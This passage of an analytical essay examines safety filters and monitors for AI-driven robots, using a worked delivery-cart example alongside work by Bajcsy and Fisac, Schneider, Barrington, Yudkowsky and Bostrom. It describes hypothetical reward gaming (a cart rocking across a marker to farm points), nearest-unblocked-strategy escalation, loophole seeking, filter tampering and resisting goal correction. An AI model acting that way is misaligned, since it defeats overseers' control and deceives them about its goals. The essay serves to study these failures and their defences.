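where z′ is the next internal picture and E averages over what the system might observe. The safe set contains every z for which V(z) is at least zero. The adversary makes the filter prepare for the worst allowed response without having to estimate how likely each response is.

The choice of allowed responses strongly affects the safe speed. Suppose a worker stands on the track 4 m from the cart, and the failure set contains any collision while the cart is moving. At speed v, the cart needs v seconds and v²/2 metres to stop. If the worker may move towards it at up to w m/s, the cart is safe only if v²/2 + wv is at most 4. This gives a speed limit of about 2.8 m/s if the worker stands still, 2 m/s if he may walk at 1 m/s, and 1.1 m/s if he may run at 3 m/s.

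That still wouldn't stop the cart from frightening him into a fall. The designers would have to add falls to the failure set and model how he reacts to an approaching cart. If they assume that any movement might make him jump and fall, the cart can never move while he is there.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filter of this kind works with any task policy, provided the system starts in a state its monitor correctly classifies as safe and people respond within the allowed range. Their proof extends the containment argument to people, but it guarantees only that the system never enters a state it classifies as a possible failure. If the system is wrong about the person, it can harm them without registering a failure.

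To build such a filter, engineers would need a model of how each action changes a person's beliefs, a bound on what the person might do next, and a way to recognize harm that cameras can't show. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that generative models trained on large amounts of human behaviour could help with all three. Their paper is a research proposal and doesn't test a complete filter.

### A list with no natural end

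A household robot faces many hazards besides terrain, including bleach, peanuts, hot stoves, loose lamps and others that designers won't think of. Even a complete list of dangerous objects would leave out dangerous combinations, such as two cleaners that are harmless on their own but produce a toxic gas when mixed.

Bajcsy and Fisac propose that designers supply universal rules and that a generative model fill in common-sense hazards. Users could report personal needs such as allergies, and the system could infer others from their behaviour. This is a good way to avoid writing the whole list by hand, but it replaces a list people can check with a learned model whose omissions are hard to find. It also doesn't help when the danger lies in a reason the user keeps secret, as with the person who wants to burn the cat.

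### Depending on the model that names the hazards

A barrier function can't enforce a rule about a hazard that the vision model misses. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on 250 images in which a robot had broken a rule and 250 in which it hadn't. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized only 56% of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognized 86% but raised a false alarm on 64% of the images without one. The team therefore used distances from the simulator to define failure when training its filter, so its main results don't include these errors.

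These were single images, and newer models may do better, but the HazardArena judge also had gaps. Even a model with high average accuracy could fail if an optimizing policy favours the cases the model gets wrong, as with the wet lane. The policy and filter may also share blind spots. Tabbara and colleagues' filter takes its image and text features from π0.5, a model that itself controls robots.

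Speed is another problem. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, argue that large language and vision models can be too slow to run inside a filter's control loop. Kim and colleagues run their model separately and request a new prediction every second, while the filter updates 50 times a second. A cart moving at 2 m/s would travel 2 m between predictions, so the filter has to rely on predictions that may be out of date.

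Bajcsy and Fisac accept that learned components will probably limit designers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare disasters remain possible. They also argue that these assurances will improve as AI models do. That seems plausible for ordinary mistakes, but a stronger task policy may also get better at finding the filter's remaining errors, so the policy's capability relative to the filter's matters as well as the filter's accuracy.

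Designers can limit the damage by keeping the physical guarantee separate from the language model. If the model misses the workbench, the cart should still stop before the wall. New rules can undermine this guarantee if they conflict with old ones, as the tall load's limit on braking conflicted with stopping before the wall.

### When no action is safe

Physical filters often rely on a fallback such as standing still, but widening the failure set can make that fallback unsafe. Suppose the cart carries a bottle of medicine with an unreadable label, and the failure set includes both giving a patient the wrong medicine and letting the patient miss a dose. Delivering the bottle might cause the first failure, and waiting might cause the second. No action is safe in the worst case, so the cart is outside the safe set before it moves, and the containment theorem no longer applies.

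Adding distant consequences makes this more common, because almost any delivery could contribute to some harm through enough later choices by other people. Designers could permit an action if its probability of harm is low enough. But with a limit of one in 100,000 per delivery, a fleet making 100,000 deliveries a day could still cause harm about once a day. An optimizing policy might use most of that allowance, as the theorem about safety budgets suggests.

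Graded risk is another option. In *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026) consider a robot carrying a cup of water near a laptop. A foundation model scores how dangerous it is to hold the cup in each direction from the laptop, and the software lowers the score where a shelf would catch a spill. Their planner must avoid collisions, but it treats the risk of a spill as a penalty to minimize. It therefore usually has a path available, though it will carry the water over the laptop if a detour has a higher penalty. Zheng and colleagues put graded risk into the filter itself, using estimates of an object's motion, height, contact severity and heat, and have demonstrated this in a simulated restaurant.

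Bajcsy and Fisac rely mainly on limiting what the filter must cover. They reserve hard constraints for critical needs and let designers exclude some human behaviour, such as a person knowingly taking a harmful action. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which its guarantee applies. Narrowing that domain enlarges the safe set, but the guarantee no longer covers what the designers left out.

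Designers can sometimes make the real setting match the narrow domain. They could fence off the cart's track, admit workers only when the power is off, and load the cart only with sealed boxes that someone has checked. The remaining hazards would mostly be collisions, which a physical filter handles well, and the filter could also keep the cart from driving out through an open gate. People would still have to check the boxes and control the gate. This arrangement suits a warehouse much better than a home, where a robot is useful largely because it can handle unfamiliar objects around people.

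## Constraints on states and constraints on goals

Fences and sealed boxes limit what the cart can do without changing its policy's objective. Let T be the set of runs a machine can produce, and let U be the agent's objective, which scores each run. A goal-directed agent looks for the run in T with the highest score. A constraint on states removes runs from T, while a constraint on goals changes U.

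From 4 m away, an objective of arriving early ranks the crash (2.83 seconds) above the fastest safe run (4 seconds). A filter removes the crash from T, so the agent makes the 4-second run, but the ranking is unchanged, and the crash is the agent's best run again if the filter fails. If the designers instead change the objective so that a crash scores worst, the agent makes the same 4-second run. The two carts move identically until a filter fails, when only the agent with the original objective can score higher by crashing.

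### One crash, four constraints

Suppose the cart loses one point for every second it takes to arrive, and the designers want to prevent a crash.

An external filter brakes the cart at the boundary and leaves the scoring alone.

With a 10-point penalty for crashing, a crash scores about −12.8 and the fastest safe run scores −4, so a policy that has learned this reward brakes by itself. But the policy still trades crashes against time. If deliveries become urgent and each second subtracts 20 points, the safe run scores −80 and the crash about −67, so crashing is better again. Even at the original rate, the policy can improve its expected score by accepting an extra crash risk of up to about 1% to save a tenth of a second.

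An agent with an internal prohibition on crashing rejects any plan it expects to end in a crash, regardless of the plan's reward or the task's urgency. But the agent applies the rule using its own beliefs, so if it mistakes a wet lane for a dry one, it can crash without knowingly breaking the rule. It also still gets more reward for arriving early, which gives it a reason to look for plans the rule doesn't cover.

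The designers could also choose a goal that crashing never helps achieve, such as stopping as soon as possible at a marker 1 m from the wall. If the brakes slow the cart at only 0.8 m/s² instead of 1, it still stops about 0.6 m short of the wall. This works only for jobs that don't require reaching the wall, and it removes the incentive for only one harm, so the cart might still deliver bleach.

| Constraint | Each second costs 20 points | Same policy on a cart without a filter | A speed-only policy takes over |
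|---|---|---|---|
| External filter | No crash | Crash | No crash |
| Penalty of 10 points | Crash | No crash | Crash |
| Prohibition the agent holds | No crash | No crash | Crash |
| Goal of stopping at the marker | No crash | No crash | Crash |

The filter protects one machine, whatever policy runs on it. The other three constraints stay with the policy when it is moved to another machine, and they depend on training having produced the policy the designers intended. A network trained with a crash penalty may have learned to avoid crashes, or only to brake near walls that look like the ones in its training.

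### The best safe pursuit of a wrong reward

The theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* shows that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the return a policy can safely achieve. It requires the reward to be bounded and to stay the same over time, but not to be correct. If the designers specify the wrong reward, a good enough learner with a perfect filter will therefore pursue the wrong goal as well as it safely can. This last point is an inference from the theorem, and the paper doesn't claim it.

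Suppose the designers want parcels delivered to the marker, but the reward is one point each time the cart crosses it. The policy issues a new command every tenth of a second. By alternating full acceleration and full braking, it can rock the cart across the marker at no more than 0.05 m/s, moving about a millimetre each way. This earns ten points a second without delivering anything, while a real delivery earns one point in about 3.5 seconds. The value of h stays close to 2, so the filter never intervenes.

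The filter may even help the policy learn the wrong goal faster, as it did with the intended goal in the paper's Circle task.

The filter still limits the damage the wrong reward can cause. The rocking cart wastes a shift but hits nothing. If the counter had been on the wall, an unfiltered cart might have earned its points by ramming the wall.

### Nearest unblocked strategies

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, that banning one bad behaviour often leads to a similar one. If an agent ranks plan X highest and its designers penalize X, the agent may next choose the plan most like X that escapes the penalty.

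In the entry's example, an AI system has the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that isn't on their list. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin. Eventually the programmers can no longer change its goal, and it considers altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

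The argument has three preconditions:

- The agent chooses plans by their consequences, or searches in some other way that can lead from X to a similar plan.
- The domain is too rich for the designers to identify every relevant alternative. In noughts and crosses, they could ban the centre square and be certain that no other square plays the same part.
- The designers have no exact test for what they want. Nobody can list every good chess move, but checkmate has an exact definition, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches.

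According to the entry, businesses often respond to a new law with a practice that barely complies, though people are a poor analogy for algorithms. A commenter named Paul accepts much of the argument but doubts that reasonable people would keep trying to build a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions. If he is right, the argument is less relevant, but it would still apply to anyone who did build such a system.

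Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*, considered whether an agent could learn the general rule behind the patches its designers add. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid breaking white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They could keep adding colours to the ban, or they could have the robot infer that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong asks whether patches about vases, cats and paintings could eventually teach a robot something as different as not imprisoning small children, without also teaching it to manipulate people. He leaves the question open, and in a later comment he says he no longer really agrees with the post.

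Another commenter is more hopeful, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules and "no vases" is simpler than "no white vases". The reply is that the unwanted rule is sometimes simpler. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits the rewards. The refusal training in *HazardArena* worked well on hazards like those in its examples, but Armstrong's question is about hazards unlike those.

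How far the argument applies to a safety filter depends on what the filter forbids. Suppose the cart starts 4 m from the wall and is rewarded for arriving early. The designers try a series of rules for the last 2 m.

| Rule for the last 2 m | Fastest plan that complies | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accelerate fully | 2.83 m/s |
| No full acceleration | Accelerate at 0.99 m/s² | 2.82 m/s |
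| No acceleration | Coast | 2 m/s |
| Brake at 0.5 m/s² or more | Brake at 0.5 m/s² | 1.41 m/s |
| Keep v² at or below 2d | Brake fully | 0 m/s |

The bans on acceleration and weak braking restrict methods, and each leaves a similar method that still ends in a crash. The rule on v² restricts states instead. Every way of hitting the wall, including ways nobody has thought of, must pass through states with v² above 2d, so a sound filter blocks them all. The nearest unblocked plan is the run along the boundary, which doesn't end in a crash. The richness precondition fails for collisions with the wall because two numbers, v and d, describe everything that matters.

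The argument still applies fully to harms outside the failure set. Suppose the designers stop the cart from rushing at the worker on its track by limiting its approach speed to 0.5 m/s. The cart still arrives sooner if he jumps aside, so the policy may learn to sound the horn. If the designers disconnect the horn, it may learn to rev the motor.

Arbital recommends approving conservative categories of plans instead of allowing everything except a list of bad ones. A safe set already does this for physical states, because the filter keeps the machine out of every state outside the set. Loading the cart only with boxes that someone has checked does the same for cargo. Listing the permitted ways for a robot to affect people is much harder.

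### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security has a theory of which rules a monitor can enforce. An execution monitor watches a running program and stops it if its next step would break a rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), showed that a monitor can enforce a rule only if it meets three conditions:

- The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other possible runs.
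- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Roughly, a safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Schneider notes that the result does not materially change if the monitor replaces the bad step with an acceptable one, as a safety filter does.

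Staying in the safe set is a safety property, because a run that leaves the set does so at a definite moment. The requirement that the cart eventually deliver its parcel is not a safety property, because a cart that has stood still for an hour could still deliver it. A monitor that only rules out bad steps therefore can't guarantee that the cart delivers the parcel.

There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can stop the program, but time keeps passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. Momentum causes a similar problem for the cart, so its filter has to keep h, and not just d, from falling below zero.

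Momentum also makes it harder to combine rules. Several of Schneider's monitors can run together and enforce all their rules, since halting the program never breaks a rule of this kind. A moving cart can't halt instantly, so two physical filters may require incompatible commands, as when the tall load limited braking.

Other rules fail because they depend on more than one run. Whether a program leaks a secret through its output depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. One run doesn't contain that information, so no monitor can enforce the rule "don't leak the secret" exactly.

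Schneider doesn't discuss intent, but the same reasoning seems to apply to it. A monitor that judges only the run has to treat the early-arrival planner and the crash-seeking one alike when their commands are identical. The planners differ in what they would have done in other circumstances, for instance if a siding had offered a faster route that avoided the wall. This problem is more basic than the one with the bottles of water and bleach, because a scanner could have told the bottles apart, but even a complete physical record of the run would not distinguish the planners.

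Designers can get around this limit by using information from outside the run, such as an analysis of the policy before deployment or a test on a simulated track with a siding. Schneider's definition of a monitor excludes such methods, and he leaves open how much more they could enforce. But a policy can pass such a test and misbehave afterwards, as one did in Langlois and Everitt's supervised task.

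A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one. A kitchen robot that never touches the stove can't use it to burn the cat, but it also can't cook dinner. Schneider warns of this drawback and notes that, in the extreme case, the stricter rule accepts no runs at all.

### Prohibitions the agent holds

If a monitor can't judge intent, designers might try to train the agent itself to refuse harmful acts. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for absolute constraints, which rule out certain acts however much value they would produce.

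The main argument for such a constraint is that it works as a failsafe. Suppose an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people. Either people want it to do that, or its goals are wrong. If the chance that people would want this was one in a billion beforehand, and the chance that its goals were wrong was one in a hundred, then wrong goals are now about ten million times more likely than the alternative. A ban on mass killing would therefore improve the system's behaviour in almost every case where it made a difference.

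The ban has to be worded carefully. Barrington warns that a system forbidden to kill might instead make people so miserable that they take their own lives, an example of a nearest unblocked strategy. The decision rule also has to allow for some risk. Every real trip carries some chance of a crash, so a cart with an infinite crash penalty, the simplest way to express an absolute ban, would never leave the dock.

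Barrington's agent instead estimates how badly each plan can be expected to violate its duties, and rounds the estimate to the nearest multiple of some number n. It picks the plan with the smallest rounded violation and breaks ties by ordinary value. If a crash counts as 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.01, any crash risk below 0.5% rounds to zero. The agent can then choose among the plans below that threshold by weighing speed against the remaining risk.

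This creates a new boundary, and an optimizer can take risks just below it. If speed is valuable enough, the cart may take a crash risk of 0.49% on every trip, which over 1,000 trips means about five crashes on average. Barrington recognizes that an agent could split one forbidden risk into many permitted ones, and suggests rounding more finely as the agent takes more risk. That would help, but the agent would have to record its past risks honestly.

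The rounding also violates a standard principle of rational choice. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. Firing would kill her but save many others if the loaded chamber is next, and would only frighten her otherwise. Ronnie shouldn't fire if he knows the next chamber is loaded or if he knows it is empty. But if he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing may round to zero, and the chance of saving many people then favors firing. Barrington replies that this isn't irrational by absolutists' standards, because they don't judge acts only by their outcomes. The reply is reasonable, but designers would still have to predict an agent that reverses its decision once it learns the facts, whatever they are.

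Designers could train such an agent by penalizing unacceptable risks even when they turn out well. They would penalize it for giving a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the drug cured the headache. They would penalize the cart for leaving the safe set, even on runs where a headwind happens to stop it before the wall.

Barrington also describes a two-module system in which a maximizer proposes acts and a vetoer refuses any with too much risk of violating a duty. This resembles a task policy paired with a safety filter, except that the vetoer judges acts by moral risk. The maximizer has no prohibitions of its own. Barrington expects it to learn that vetoed acts are worth nothing, but it could also learn which harmful acts the vetoer fails to recognize.

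An absolute constraint could be especially useful for protecting the filter. Barrington's agent would prefer that nobody press its off switch, but would have a duty not to interfere if someone did. A similar duty not to tamper with the filter would help if the designers had missed a physical route to it. Barrington concedes that such systems would still be "motivated to find loopholes in their duties", so the duty would supplement a separate processor and a locked cabinet but couldn't replace them.

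### Capability control and motivation selection

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a similar distinction for AI systems in general, between capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what a system can do. *Motivation selection method* defines motivation selection as an attempt to prevent bad outcomes by influencing the system's goals.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the book *Superintelligence*, lists several kinds of capability control. Boxing restricts a system's contact with the world, stunting limits its abilities or information, and tripwires shut it down if it crosses a boundary. A physical envelope is a kind of boxing whose boundary triggers a correction instead of a shutdown. The guide also counts incentives as capability control. A crash penalty is hard to classify because it is an incentive if the agent already aims at reward,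 but it selects motives if training with it changes what the agent aims at.

The best argument for capability control is that it doesn't require knowing the system's goals. The philosopher John Danaher's summary, *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), describes the aim as limiting a system so that, "whatever its motivations might be, it cannot pose a threat". A sound filter achieves this for the harms in its failure set.

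The reading guide is less optimistic about capability control, which it calls "helpful in the short term while we find better solutions", because a restrained system may lose out to an unrestrained one built by somebody less careful. It adds that this could be too pessimistic, since a controlled system might be almost as useful, or might help people reach a more stable situation. The pessimism seems misplaced for collisions, because a good filter reduces useful performance only slightly and most customers want a cart that avoids crashing. The pessimism is more convincing for filters that cover meaning, such as the language filter that left a robot arm able to wipe up only 6% of the dirt.

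Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it. A supervisor who checks the marker at the end of the day would catch the rocking cart after one shift, but the rocking could continue for weeks if everyone relies on the crossing counter and the filter's clean record.

A physical filter can create false confidence in a policy because it prevents crashes, the most visible sign that the policy is bad. A year without collisions is good evidence about the filter, brakes and sensors under that policy, but very weak evidence about the policy's goal, because a planner trying to crash would have had the same record. Arbital raises a similar worry about patches to an AI system's goals, warning that pressure to have a system "not exhibiting any immediately visible problems today" won't produce one that stays safe as it becomes more capable.

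The worry is a good reason not to treat a clean record as evidence about goals, but not a reason to remove the filter. Operators can keep it on the real machine and test the policy's goal separately in a simulator. *Superintelligence 14*, another instalment of the reading guide, reports Bostrom's view that the question is which set of methods suits the situation. For the cart, the designers could keep the filter, reward stopping at the marker when the job allows it, and have the recipients count the parcels. If the reward were still wrong, the cart would stop before the wall and the recipients would notice that nothing had arrived.
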